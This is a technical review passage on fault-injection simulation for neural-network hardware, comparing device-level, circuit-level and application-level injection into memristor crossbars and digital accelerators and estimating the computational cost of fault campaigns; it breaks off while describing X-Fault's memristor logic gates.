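# Fault-injection simulators for deep learning: device-level and application-level injection, and what each costs at scale

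## Faults, neural-network hardware and the levels at which a fault can be simulated

A fault-injection simulator runs a neural network with simulated hardware faults to measure how much they reduce its accuracy. Radiation can flip a bit in a chip's memory, a worn storage cell can stop accepting new values, and electrical noise can corrupt a result partway through a calculation. In a network that steers a car or reads a medical scan, such a fault can change the answer without any crash or warning. The most realistic test is to put a real chip in front of a neutron beam and count the wrong answers, but this requires a beam facility and a finished chip, and the beam sometimes ruins the chip. Most researchers therefore inject faults in simulation.

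A fault-injection simulator can insert a fault into a model of the hardware, down to a single memory cell or circuit register, or directly into the numbers that the network's software handles. Modeling the hardware is faithful but slow, while changing the numbers in software is fast but leaves out much of what the hardware does. The difference in speed can reach several orders of magnitude, so the choice often determines which networks can be tested at all.

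### From a fault to a wrong answer

A fault is a physical defect or disturbance, and an error is the wrong value it causes. The system fails only if the error changes its output. Suppose a chip stores the weight 0.5 as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which dominates any sum it enters. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which would alter hardly any classifier's answer. The effect also depends on the stored value. Flipping the top exponent bit of 2.0, for example, gives zero. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) plots this dependence for one layer of a small image classifier, with 65,536 injections per bit position. For a given bit, accuracy fell sharply over some ranges of the original value and barely changed over others.

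A fault is masked when its effect disappears before reaching the output, which can happen at any stage. A memory cell stuck at 1 does no harm while it is supposed to hold a 1. An activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero erases any error that leaves a negative number negative. A classifier still predicts the same class if all its outputs shift but the largest remains the largest.

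Researchers can measure how often faults are masked in a small network. *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2025) reports results for every permanent single-bit fault in the weights of ResNet-20, an image classifier with 268,346 weights. Each weight has 32 bits and each bit can stick at 0 or at 1, which makes 17,174,144 possible faults. Only 1.16% of them changed the network's top prediction. Half of the faults could have no effect because the bit was stuck at the value it already stored. Of the other half, about 2.3% changed the top prediction.

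Faults also differ in how long they last. *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* (Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) divides them into permanent faults, which are irreversible physical damage, and transient faults, which come from an outside disturbance and pass. The usual model of permanent damage is the stuck-at fault, where a cell or signal keeps one value whatever the circuit writes to it. The usual model of a transient fault is the bit flip, which the next write corrects. In weights, however, a bit flip can act like a permanent fault, because a network in use reads its weights repeatedly and seldom rewrites them. The flip may corrupt every answer until someone reloads the model.

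Wear falls between the two. In *Fault Injection in Native Logic-in-Memory Computation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Staudigl, Fetz and colleagues (2023) describe roughly this pattern over the life of a resistive memory: environmental changes cause occasional bit flips throughout, and the cells degrade with age and begin to stick towards the end.

Stuck-at faults and bit flips are convenient because software can imitate both by changing a bit, but they do not cover every fault mechanism in modern chips. The survey lists delayed signals, broken lines, shorts between neighbouring lines and transient pulses as mechanisms that still need their own fault models.

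### Memristor crossbars

Much of the work on fault injection concerns hardware built from memristors, which are two-terminal devices whose resistance stores a value and keeps it when the power is off. Resistive RAM (ReRAM) is memory made of memristors. A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memristor at each crossing. It can compute with the weights where they are stored, which avoids constant traffic between memory and processor.

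Aguirre, Sebastian and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware implementation of memristor-based artificial neural networks*, explain how. The chip applies each input number as a voltage V on one row of the grid. Each weight sits at a crossing as a conductance G, the inverse of resistance. By Ohm's law the current through one memristor is V × G, which does the multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law the currents flowing into a column wire add up, which does the sum. The current at the foot of column j is then

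I_j = V_1·G_1j + V_2·G_2j + … + V_n·G_nj

and every column delivers its own sum at the same moment. A conductance cannot be negative, so a common design spends two memristors on each weight and subtracts one current from the other.

*Analog neural network–based wireless receiver* describes a radio-receiver chip that stores each matrix value as one of about 255 conductance levels between 2.55 and 650 microsiemens. If two rows receive 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and their memristors are set to 100 and 50 microsiemens, the column carries 10 + 10 = 20 microamperes. If the second memristor sticks at 650 microsiemens, the current rises to 140 microamperes. The error is proportional to the voltage on the second row, so there is no error when that voltage is zero.

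Real arrays deviate from the ideal formula even when nothing is broken, and a fault simulator that uses only that formula misses these deviations. *MemIntelli* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) models several of the causes. Conductance varies from device to device and from one use to the next, which the paper describes with a lognormal distribution fitted to measurements. The wires have resistance, so a voltage weakens along a row. The converters at the edges of the array round values when they turn digital inputs into voltages and currents back into digital numbers. Once the model includes wire resistance and stray capacitance, the output is no longer a plain weighted sum, and describing it requires differential equations.

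### Two-state devices and binary networks

A crossbar can avoid the converters if it uses only two resistance states, high and low. In logic-in-memory (LIM), memristors act as switches that implement logic gates inside the crossbar. Staudigl, Sturm and colleagues (2022) write in *X-Fault* that LIM is slower and less dense than analog computation, but that two widely separated states are harder to confuse than many close ones. LIM suits networks whose arithmetic is already binary.

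A binary neural network (BNN) restricts its weights and most of its activations to +1 and −1. Write +1 as the bit 1 and −1 as the bit 0. The product of two such numbers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, and agreement is exactly what the logic gate XNOR detects. A dot product of four elements then looks like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | |
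| Weight | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | |
| Product | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | sum = 2 |
| Input as bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Weight as bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| XNOR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | count of ones = 3 |

The sum is twice the number of ones minus the length of the vector, or 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. So a crossbar that performs XNOR on many pairs of bits at once, with a counter beside it, can do most of the network's computation. In X-Fault's hardware model, the counting and the other non-binary steps run in CMOS, the ordinary transistor circuitry next to the crossbar.

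A fault that inverts one XNOR result changes the sum by two. Suppose the next layer receives only the sign of the sum, with zero counting as positive. In the example, any single inversion makes the sum 0 or 4, so the sign stays positive and the fault is masked. Inverting two of the three ones makes the sum −2, so the next layer gets the wrong bit.

Binary weights reduce a network's accuracy. Staudigl, Sturm and colleagues cite 98.4% for a binary network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, but about 40% for another on ImageNet, a far harder set of photographs in a thousand classes. Staudigl, Fetz and colleagues list later binary networks that reach 65%.

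### Digital accelerators

The other hardware is more conventional. A digital accelerator has an array of multiply-accumulate units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. In a systolic array, the units form a grid, and inputs and weights move between neighbouring units through small registers, one step per clock cycle. Graphics processors organise the work differently, but most of it consists of the same multiplications and additions.

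Because the units share and reuse data, a fault's position in the chip affects how many outputs it corrupts. A bit flip in the register that holds a unit's running total corrupts one output, but a flip in a register that passes a weight along can travel with the weight, so that every later unit on the path multiplies by the wrong number. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) make this a central objection to injecting faults in software alone, since flipping a single bit in an output array does not reproduce the several wrong outputs that one flipped register bit can cause. Faults in control registers, which direct the data instead of holding it, add other error patterns. Permanent faults spread further. Each unit does the arithmetic for many neurons in turn, so one broken unit amounts to many broken neurons, as Ruospo and colleagues note in their survey.

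### The levels of simulation

A simulator has to stop somewhere in its description of the machine. In rough order from most to least physical, the usual stopping points are these:

| Level | What the simulator represents | Where the fault goes |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | The voltage and current in every component, as SPICE programs compute them | A component, such as one memristor's resistance |
| Single device | The state of each memristor and every operation on it | One memristor |
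| Gate or register-transfer level (RTL) | A digital chip's logic gates, or its registers and the logic between them, clock cycle by clock cycle | A gate's output, or one bit of a register in a given cycle |
| Instruction | The instructions a processor executes and the registers a program can use | A register, or the input or output of an instruction |
| Application | Weights, activations and operation results, as arrays of numbers | A number in one of those arrays |

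No single system covers all five rows, because single-device simulation applies to memristor hardware, while simulation of gates, registers and instructions applies to digital chips. Some authors add a level above RTL, the microarchitectural level, which models the chip's buffers and memories but not its pipeline registers or control signals.

Memristor papers use "device level" in two senses. Aguirre and colleagues use it for simulations that compute accurate physical models of the device, which makes them slow. Staudigl, Fetz and colleagues apply it to X-Fault, where a memristor is an object with two possible states and, if it is faulty, a label such as "stuck at high resistance". X-Fault does not model partial switching or drifting conductance. In this second sense, device-level injection means assigning faults to individual memristors and simulating every operation on them. It tracks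 where each fault is and when an operation involves it, but assumes the electrical behaviour rather than computing it.

Simulating a fault at a higher level in the table can skew the results in either direction. An application-level injector tends to overstate the harm per physical fault because it starts from a number that is already wrong, whereas a low-level fault may be masked before it reaches any number the software can access. The injector may also understate the harm by corrupting one value where the hardware would have corrupted a whole row. Which effect is larger depends on the chip and the fault, and you can find out only by comparing the results with those from a lower level or from real hardware.

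In their survey, Ruospo and colleagues grade the methods' exactness by judgement, as "low" for software-level simulation, "medium-high" for hardware-level simulation and "very high" for radiation tests. They grade the time for one injection as "low" in software and "high" in a hardware model. They give the example of a convolutional network with only seven layers, for which simulating inference on a single input at RTL can take about 25 minutes. At that speed, testing one fault on 10,000 images would take 174 days.

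Instruction-level injection is faster, though still slow. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024), injecting 10,496 permanent faults into the registers of a graphics processor took about 60 hours, or about 20 seconds per fault. Injecting 1,536 into its arithmetic units took about 36 hours, or about 84 seconds per fault. An application-level campaign on the network's weights took about 3 hours. The two campaigns ran on different machines and injected different sets of faults, so the totals of 96 and 3 hours give only a rough indication of the gap.

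### What a campaign costs

A campaign is the full set of injection runs behind one result. For the memristor studies its cost is a simple product:

cost = fault types × injection rates × random placements × inputs × time per inference

The inputs to a fault-injection experiment are usually a standard test set, which for MNIST means 10,000 images. The injection rate is the share of devices or operations that the researcher makes faulty in a run. The same rate can be harmless in one part of the array and ruinous in another, so researchers test several random placements of the faults. Staudigl, Fetz and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times with a new random seed. The earlier X-Fault experiments used 20 repetitions and only a subset of the test images.

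An experiment with 3 fault types, 10 fault rates, 100 placements and 10,000 images requires 30 million inferences. On one machine, these take a little over 8 hours at one millisecond each, about 347 days at one second each, and about 1,400 years at the 25 minutes of the RTL example. Several machines can share the runs because no run depends on another, but a thousand machines would still need more than a year for the slowest case. This is not an unusually large experiment, and producing the same curves separately for each of five layers would require five times as many inferences.

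### Sampling the faults

One factor in the cost shrinks with the help of statistics. If the question is what share of all possible single faults changes the network's answer, there is no need to try them all, just as a pollster need not ask every voter. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, set out the standard formula for the number of faults to draw at random:

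n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²·p(1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, and t is a constant that depends on the confidence level (2.58 for 99%). The probability that a fault causes a failure, p, is unknown beforehand, so the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n.

For ResNet-20, the number of possible faults N is 17,174,144. With a margin of 1%, e²(N − 1) is about 1,717 and t²·p(1 − p) is about 1.66, so the denominator is about 1,033 and the sample size n is 16,625. The sample hardly grows for larger networks. MobileNetV2, with 141 million possible faults, needs 16,639. To check the samples against a full result, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues ran every ResNet-20 fault on all 10,000 test images, which took about 37 days. At the same speed, 16,625 faults would take under an hour.

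A 1% margin is wide when the true failure rate is 1.16%, since it nominally allows anything from 0.16% to 2.16%. Tightening the margin to 0.1% raises the one-step sample to about 1.5 million faults. The sample is this large partly because the calculation cautiously assumes p = 0.5, whereas rare failures need fewer runs for the same margin. In their 2025 paper, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues instead sample in rounds and use each round's measured failure rate in the next calculation. On ResNet-20 they reached the 1% margin with 980 faults on average and the 0.1% margin with about 70,000.

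The formula also assumes that each trial has two outcomes, that the trials are independent and fixed in number, and that every trial has the same probability of failure. The last assumption is acceptable when faults are drawn at random from the whole network and only the overall failure rate is being estimated. It fails when the same sample is used to identify the most vulnerable layer or bit, because the probability of failure differs between layers and between bits. The sample also contains too few faults in some layers; only 27 of the 16,625 fall in ResNet-20's first layer. Sampling every bit position in every layer separately solves the problem but requires 4.9 million injections. The 2023 paper reduces this to 207,837 by estimating p for each bit position from how far a flip there moves the weights on average.

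Bires and colleagues later reduced the number of injections further. They divide the values in each layer into ranges that respond similarly to a bit flip, and inject more faults into the ranges that are common and hard to predict. They report needing up to 72 times fewer injections than the 2023 layer-and-bit method, with averages of 45 times fewer for activations and 11 times fewer for weights.

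These formulas count single faults. When a campaign makes 10% of a crossbar's devices faulty at once, there are far too many possible arrangements to test them all, so the hundred random placements are a sample.

Sampling reduces the number of runs but not the length of each. *DeepVigor+* (Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues, 2024) still describes the run times of statistical injection on large networks as considerably long, even for software injection. At 25 minutes per inference, 16,625 faults with one image each would take one machine 289 days. A larger sample also does not correct a poor fault model, and Bires and colleagues state that they assume single-bit flips and do not consider multi-bit or correlated faults.

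## Circuit simulation of faulty memristor arrays, and the fast models that replace it

A circuit simulator such as SPICE works from a netlist, a list of components and their connections. To inject a fault, the researcher changes a component's value in the netlist. *Stuck-at Faults in ReRAM Neuromorphic Circuit Array* (Sawal and Wong, 2024) does this for a whole but tiny classifier, using the commercial simulator Spectre.

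The network classifies 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 50, 20 and 8 neurons. After training in software on 1,617 images, it classified 96.67% of 180 test images correctly. A Python program then converted the weights to conductances, wrote the netlist and ran the circuit simulations in parallel. Four ReRAM arrays hold the weights, and signals pass between them in analog form. The first array has 3,250 pairs of memristors, one for each combination of its 50 outputs and 65 inputs (64 pixels and one constant).

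Sawal and Wong damaged whole regions of the first array rather than scattering faults at random. The regions had shapes such as a disc, a ring or a band of rows, to imitate uneven etching at the factory or local damage in use. In the main experiment, the memristors in a region were either all stuck on, at 1.8 millisiemens, or all stuck off, at zero. For most shapes, accuracy stayed above 90% up to about 300 damaged pairs, roughly a tenth of the array, and then dropped significantly. A stuck-off disc with a radius of 36.5% of the array's size reduced accuracy to 47.78%. Stuck-on and stuck-off faults had the same effect, which is odd at first sight because one state conducts heavily and the other not at all.

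### Why equal faults cancel

The explanation is in how the circuit stores a weight: as a pair of memristors on neighbouring columns, whose currents it subtracts. The output voltage for column i is

V_out,i = f(I_i⁺ − I_i⁻) = f(Σ_j V_j·(G_ji⁺ − G_ji⁻))

where V_j is the voltage on row j and f converts current to voltage. For a positive weight, G⁺ carries the value and G⁻ sits at the lowest conductance as a reference. For a negative weight the roles are reversed.

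Suppose a row applies 0.1 volts to a pair of devices set to 400 and 4.4 microsiemens. The pair contributes 40 − 0.44, or about 39.6 microamperes. If both devices stick on at 1,800 microsiemens, it contributes 180 − 180 = 0. If both stick off, it also contributes zero. Either fault sets the weight to zero, and networks often tolerate losing some weights.

If only the reference device sticks on, the contribution is 40 − 180 = −140 microamperes, so a modest positive weight becomes a large negative one. Sawal and Wong also tested damaged pairs whose two devices were stuck at different values. Accuracy fell below 60% even when the diameter of the damaged disc was 10% of the array's size. They equate this disc with about 10% of the pairs, but a disc that small would cover less than 1% of a square array, so the amount of damage is uncertain. When both stuck values were below the normal operating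 range, accuracy stayed high, because the difference between two tiny conductances is also tiny.

An injector that works only on weights stores one number for each pair of devices, proportional to G⁺ − G⁻. Setting that number to zero models a pair with equal conductances well. No single value models every unequal pair, because the resulting weight depends on which device failed, the conductance at which it stuck and the conductance of the other device. The injector could compute that weight if it had the rule that maps weights to conductances, but this would be device-level injection.

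How often unequal pairs occur depends on what caused the damage. If 10% of devices fail independently, 18% of pairs have exactly one faulty device and 1% have two. The reassuring result for 300 damaged pairs therefore applies to regional damage that affects both devices in a pair alike. Random failures could do much more harm.

Equal faults can also change the circuit's answer. *Application of Machine Learning for Correcting Defect-induced Neuromorphic Circuit Inference Errors* (Sawal and Wong, 2025) traces one case in the last array, where the input is a 6. A damaged disc covers part of the column for the digit 7, including a pair with a strongly negative weight. Once that weight becomes zero, it no longer lowers the column's voltage, and the circuit answers 7. A larger disc changes the answer to 8. The paper also finds that which array is most vulnerable depends on the shape of the damage.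 Discs and bands of rows did the most harm in the last array, whereas rings, and damage everywhere except a central disc, did the most harm in the first.

The follow-up covers 84 fault patterns and 1,797 images, or 150,948 simulated inferences. That is a lot for circuit simulation, but far fewer than in the campaign estimated earlier, which had 3,000 patterns and 10,000 images. The network is also small, with only 4,528 parameters.

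### How the cost grows

Every crossing in an M×N crossbar has two unknown voltages, one where the memristor meets its row wire and one where it meets its column wire. Because the wires have resistance, all 2MN voltages can differ, and the ideal formula, which assumes a single voltage per wire, is not enough. Each voltage depends on its neighbours, so the simulator has to solve for them together. A 64×64 array has 8,192 unknowns, and a 256×256 array 131,072. Some designs add a diode at each crossing, and *Simulating Nonlinear Resistive Networks using a Behavioral Splitting* (2026) counts 3N² nodes for an N×N array of that kind.

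Hasan and Taha (2016), in *A Reconfigurable Low Power High Throughput Architecture for Deep Network Training*, report that SPICE needed about a day per iteration for large crossbars. They wrote a solver that guesses the node voltages, then corrects them repeatedly until they settle. It took less than a minute per iteration, and its results matched SPICE's.

A real network needs many crossbars and uses each of them many times. A convolutional layer with 3×3 filters, 512 input channels and 512 output channels has a weight matrix of 4,608 rows (3 × 3 × 512) and 512 columns. With one device per weight, splitting this matrix into 64×64 blocks takes 72 × 8 = 576 crossbars. If the layer produces a 7×7 output, each crossbar is evaluated at 49 positions, for a total of 28,224 evaluations per image. Storing each weight as a pair of devices doubles the number of devices. Chips also commonly split each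 weight across several devices and feed in each input a few bits at a time. With 16-bit weights and inputs split into 4-bit pieces, this multiplies the number of evaluations by 16.

*XbarSim* (Kolinko, Amin and colleagues, 2024) reports that HSPICE, a commercial version of SPICE, took 270 milliseconds to simulate one input to a 32×32 crossbar. The example layer fills 2,304 crossbars of that size and needs 112,896 evaluations per image, so at that speed a single image would take about 8.5 hours. HSPICE can process inputs in batches, which may shorten this somewhat.

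XbarSim took 5 milliseconds for the same array. It treats each memristor as a fixed resistor, which makes the equations linear, and splits the matrix of conductances into two triangular matrices (an LU decomposition). The decomposition is slow, but once it is done, each new input needs only a quick substitution. A 128×128 array took 1 second for one input, but 22 milliseconds per input in batches of 1,000. At the batched speed, the example layer alone, with one set of conductances, takes about 2.6 minutes per image, or 18 days for 10,000 images.

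Other specialised solvers handle larger arrays. Zhou and colleagues report that their model of a 64×64 array gives the same output as LTspice, another SPICE program, and that it solves a 1024×1024 array to an error below 0.001 within 20 iterations. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) describes a simulator that also tracks each device's state over time. The paper reports more than 28,400 time steps per second for a 512×512 array on graphics processors.

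### Non-idealities and faults

Every working crossbar has wire resistance, converter rounding and small differences between devices, which engineers call non-idealities rather than faults. A fault affects a particular place, such as a single memristor that no longer switches.

Faults and non-idealities can be hard to tell apart, since a device far outside its specification behaves much like a stuck one, and some authors count stuck devices as non-idealities. *NeuroSim V1.5* (2025), which describes a simulator for compute-in-memory chips, models stuck-at faults separately from device variation and drift. It takes 1.75% of devices stuck at low resistance and 9.0% stuck at high resistance as realistic limits for fabricated ReRAM.

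In a fault campaign, non-idealities set the baseline, so the effect of a fault is the accuracy lost beyond what the undamaged array already loses. Non-idealities are also properties of the chip and can stay the same throughout a campaign, while the faults change from run to run. Most fast crossbar models are fast because they do the slow computation once for a fixed set of conductances, so they suit non-idealities better than faults.

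### RxNN solves the circuit once

Jain, Sengupta and colleagues (2018), in *RxNN*, made it possible to test large image classifiers with wire resistance included. Their method depends on a property of resistor networks. If every memristor acts as a fixed resistor, the output currents are a linear function of the input voltages, however tangled the paths between them. A single matrix can therefore describe the whole array. RxNN computes the matrix and then runs the network with it:

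1. It cuts each layer's weight matrix into blocks the size of a crossbar and pads incomplete blocks with zeros.
2. It converts the weights in each block to conductances the device can hold, and applies a random variation to each device.
3. It writes down Kirchhoff's and Ohm's laws for every row and column, eliminates the internal voltages and obtains a "non-ideal" conductance matrix of the same size as the block.
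4. It joins the blocks and puts them where the deep-learning program Caffe normally keeps the weights.
5. For each input, it applies a model of the input converter, multiplies by the stored matrix and applies a model of the output converter.

In the third step, let v be the list of voltages across all the memristors. The row and column equations combine into A·v = V_in, where V_in repeats each row's input once per device. The output currents are I = K·v, where K contains the conductances. Eliminating v gives

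I = K·A⁻¹·V_in

and adding up the columns of K·A⁻¹ that multiply the same input leaves one number per crossing.

A column with two memristors is small enough to do by hand. Let the conductances be G_1 and G_2, and let the current leave through a sensing circuit with resistance R. The current raises the voltage at the foot of the column, which reduces the voltage across both devices, and the result is

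I = (G_1·V_1 + G_2·V_2) / (1 + R·(G_1 + G_2))

If the two devices have conductances of 100 and 50 microsiemens and R is 1,000 ohms, a value that exaggerates the effect, the denominator is 1.15. The devices then act as if their conductances were 87 and 43.5 microsiemens, which are the values in the non-ideal matrix. Inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts produce 17.4 microamperes instead of the ideal 20.

On a 64×64 array, the errors predicted by RxNN's crossbar model differed from HSPICE's by at most 0.28%, while those from MNSIM, an earlier and simpler error model, differed by up to 3.51%. Jain and colleagues report that RxNN's model is four to five orders of magnitude faster than circuit simulation. Whole networks ran only 2.5 times slower in RxNN than in ordinary Caffe.

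At this speed they could test six networks on ImageNet. With 64×64 arrays, the networks lost between 9.6% and 32% accuracy compared with ideal crossbars, and ResNet-50 lost the most. Small networks lost much less. LeNet lost 0.05% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and a small convolutional network lost 2.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The large networks also had the harder task, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. A good result on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a crossbar will suit larger networks and harder tasks.

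None of this accuracy loss comes from faults. RxNN's non-idealities include wire, driver and sensing resistance, stray current paths, converters and device variation, but not stuck devices. A fault-injection campaign on such an array would have to use the reduced accuracy as its baseline.

### Each fault pattern needs a new solution

In principle, a researcher could easily add a stuck memristor to RxNN by overwriting its conductance after the second step and running the third as usual. But the third step is the slow one, taking 0.038 seconds for a 16×16 array, 1.2 seconds for 32×32 and 61 seconds for 64×64. Doubling the side quadruples the number of devices, and the time to invert a general matrix grows with the cube of its size, so each doubling could increase the time up to 64-fold. Jain and colleagues treat this step as a one-time overhead, which is fair when the weights never change.

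A faulty memristor changes the effective weights of working devices that share its wire, so its array needs a newly solved matrix, not just a new entry for the faulty device. In the column with two memristors, if the second device sticks at 650 microsiemens, the denominator rises from 1.15 to 1.75. The faulty device then has an effective conductance of 371 microsiemens, and that of the healthy one drops from 87 to 57. Arrays without a changed device can keep their old matrices.

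The same difficulty arises in training, where the weights change after every small batch of examples. Roy, Sridharan and colleagues (2020) write in *TxSim* that RxNN's conversion step "causes great slowdown" there. One of their shortcuts solves the circuit only once every few batches, stores the relative distortion of each conductance, and applies it to the new weights in between. Another adds up only the shorter current paths through the array. This second shortcut gave negligible errors when the devices' resistance was far above that of the wires, but considerable errors when the devices' resistance was low.

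The stored distortions would be least reliable when applied to stuck-on faults. In the two-device column, the healthy device's distortion rises from 13% to 43% when its neighbour fails. A device stuck on at 1.8 millisiemens, as in Sawal and Wong's circuit, has a resistance of about 560 ohms and draws a lot of current through the wires it shares with other devices. For the same reason, two stuck-on devices cancel exactly only if wire resistance is negligible.

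How much of the speed-up survives depends on how many inputs share each fault pattern. The example layer uses every array 49 times per image, so the 1.2 seconds for a 32×32 array are spread over more evaluations as the test set grows. Set against the 270 milliseconds that HSPICE took for an array of that size, the solving time alone imposes these limits:

| Images per fault pattern | Evaluations per array | Solving time per evaluation | Highest possible speed-up |
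|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 24 ms | about 11 times |
| 100 | 4,900 | 0.24 ms | about 1,100 times |
| 10,000 | 490,000 | 0.0024 ms | about 110,000 times |

The two timings come from different papers and machines, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful. With a full test set, the speed advantage of four to five orders of magnitude can remain even if every fault pattern needs a new solution, but most of it disappears with one image per fault, as in some sampling plans.

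Simulation can still take a long time. If a random 10% of the devices are faulty, practically every array changes. The 61 seconds are probably for a single array, in which case solving all 576 of the layer's 64×64 arrays takes 9.8 hours on one machine. A hundred random placements at one injection rate would then take 41 days before the network processes its first image. The same layer in 16×16 arrays takes about 6 minutes per placement, because the smaller arrays are much faster to solve.

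A single fault takes less computation to simulate. It changes only one array, and because only one conductance in that array changes, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new solution from the old one without another full inversion. This shortcut becomes less useful as the number of stuck devices grows.

### GENIEx learns the circuit from examples

RxNN's single matrix is exact only for devices that behave as fixed resistors. In many memristors, current rises faster than voltage, and the transistor often paired with each one is also non-linear. The effective conductance therefore depends on the input, so no fixed matrix can describe the array.

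*GENIEx* (Chakraborty, Ali and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network trained to imitate the circuit simulator. The researchers ran HSPICE on crossbars with many combinations of input voltages and conductances, and recorded the ratio of the ideal to the actual current for each column. For an N×N crossbar, the emulator takes N voltages and N² conductances as input, passes them through a layer of 500 neurons and returns N ratios. Dividing each ideal current by its ratio gives an estimate of the actual current. Predicting the ratio is easier than predicting the current because the network does not have to learn multiplication.

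The baseline for GENIEx was an analytical model that includes the resistance of sources, wires and sinks but treats the devices as linear, as RxNN does. At a supply voltage of 0.25 volts, GENIEx's error against HSPICE was 7 times smaller than the analytical model's, and at 0.5 volts nearly 13 times smaller. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, GENIEx estimated that a ResNet-20 lost about 12.5 percentage points of accuracy. The analytical model overstated this loss by 12.3 points, roughly doubling it. On ImageNet it overstated the loss by 3.7 points.

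Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to the devices' non-linearity, which moves the crossbar's behaviour back towards the ideal. For the same reason, RxNN's losses of up to 32% could be too high for hardware with strongly non-linear devices. However, Jain and colleagues modelled a different, magnetic type of device, so the figures do not transfer directly.

GENIEx takes conductances as inputs, so it could simulate a new fault pattern without solving the circuit again, though its paper does not pursue this use. The training conductances came from ordinary trained networks, with varying shares of zeros, and a cluster of devices stuck on might be unlike anything in that set. Anyone using GENIEx for fault injection would have to add faulty arrays to the circuit simulations and check the results against HSPICE again.

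### Faults in current crossbar tools

Yousuf, Glasmann and colleagues (2026) include stuck devices directly in *XBTorch*, an extension of the PyTorch deep-learning library, though they class these faults as non-idealities. To simulate them, XBTorch tracks every device in a crossbar, and the user sets the percentage stuck high or low. The demonstration runs a small MNIST classifier with 150 hidden neurons on a simulated crossbar of 2,500×2,500 devices. Each weight uses a pair of devices, and XBTorch places a layer's positive and negative halves at separate random positions, so the two devices in a pair mostly fail independently. With 20% of devices stuck, pairs with one faulty device therefore outnumber pairs with two by about eight to one.

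At that rate, accuracy fell below 40%. Storing several copies of each layer in different parts of the crossbar and averaging their currents raised accuracy above 80%, within 5% of the result without stuck devices. An experiment like this needs the record of individual devices, because the copies help by having faults in different places.

XBTorch computes the column currents by multiplying noisy voltages and conductances, without solving for the voltages along the wires. Simulating a new fault pattern therefore adds almost no computation, but the model leaves out a stuck device's effect on its neighbours' products. XBTorch is more detailed than injection into weights because it represents unequal device pairs, but less detailed than circuit simulation because it omits shared wires.

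For language models, a record of every device would take too much memory, so XBTorch generates the conductances as it needs them. The published tests vary one non-ideality, the precision of the converters. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit converters lowered the average score of a model with 3.9 billion parameters from 61.8% to 55.7%, and that of a model with 830 million from 52.7% to 51.5%. The larger model still scored higher at 8 bits but lost more accuracy, although Yousuf and colleagues call it more robust.

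*Optimizing Binary and Ternary Neural Network Inference on RRAM Crossbars using CIM-Explorer* (Pelke, Cubero-Cascante and colleagues, 2025) covers networks whose weights take two or three values. CIM-Explorer compiles a trained network into crossbar operations and sends them to a simulator or, through the same interface, to a real chip. It offers six ways of mapping a binary network onto two-state memristors. The published experiments cover converter precision and device variation, but not stuck-at faults.

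They do show how much the mapping matters. A binary network for CIFAR-10 kept its original accuracy with 3-bit output converters over a wide range of settings when it used the mapping that takes the most cells. The popular XNOR mapping did worst.

The formulas for these two mappings also imply different responses to the same fault. Both can store a weight in two cells, g⁺ and g⁻, with one on and the other off. The more robust mapping multiplies the input by (g⁺ − g⁻), so the product is zero if both cells stick on or both stick off, as in Sawal and Wong's circuit. The XNOR mapping takes the current from the cell that the input selects, doubles it and subtracts one. The result for every input is therefore +1 if both cells stick on and −1 if both stick off. An injector that flips binary weights between +1 and −1 reproduces none of these outputs, because a flipped weight still responds to its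 input.

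## X-Fault: injecting faults into individual memristors

X-Fault reduces each memristor to two states, so it does not have to solve for voltages and currents as SPICE does. Staudigl and colleagues wrote it for binary networks on logic-in-memory hardware, where a faulty memristor causes errors by making a logic gate return the wrong bit.

### From a network to crossbar instructions

The user supplies a binary network in Larq, a library for such networks that runs on the machine-learning framework TensorFlow. X-Fault sends the convolutional and dense layers to the simulated crossbar, and TensorFlow computes the rest as usual. The crossbar part has four steps:

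1. A program called the mapper places each layer's weights in crossbars of a given size. It checks whether part of a filter still fits in the space left over, which saves write operations.
2. The mapper produces a file of write, read and logic instructions, with the addresses and values they need.
3. A simulated memory controller reads the file, loads the weights and inputs into the crossbar and carries out the instructions.
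4. At each access, the simulator records which row and column wires receive a voltage pulse. This record triggers the faults of the memristors involved.

The tracking is much more complex than changing a stored weight in software, but it is useful because some faults appear only when an operation uses the cell. Some also change the cell's state, so the next operation starts from a wrong value.

### Gates made of memristors

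X-Fault supports two families of logic gates, IMPLY and MAGIC. In both, low resistance represents 1 and high resistance represents 0. A voltage pulse either switches one memristor or leaves it unchanged, depending on the states of the memristors in the gate.

IMPLY, named after the logical operation of material implication, works on two memristors, p and q. It overwrites q with "not p, or q", which is 0 only if p was 1 and q was 0. IMPLY and an operation that clears a cell to 0 are together enough to build any logic function. For example, NAND, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1, takes three clock cycles and a third memristor, s. The controller clears s, then applies IMPLY from p to s, which leaves "not p" in s, and finally applies IMPLY from q to s, which leaves "not q, or not p", the NAND of p and q.

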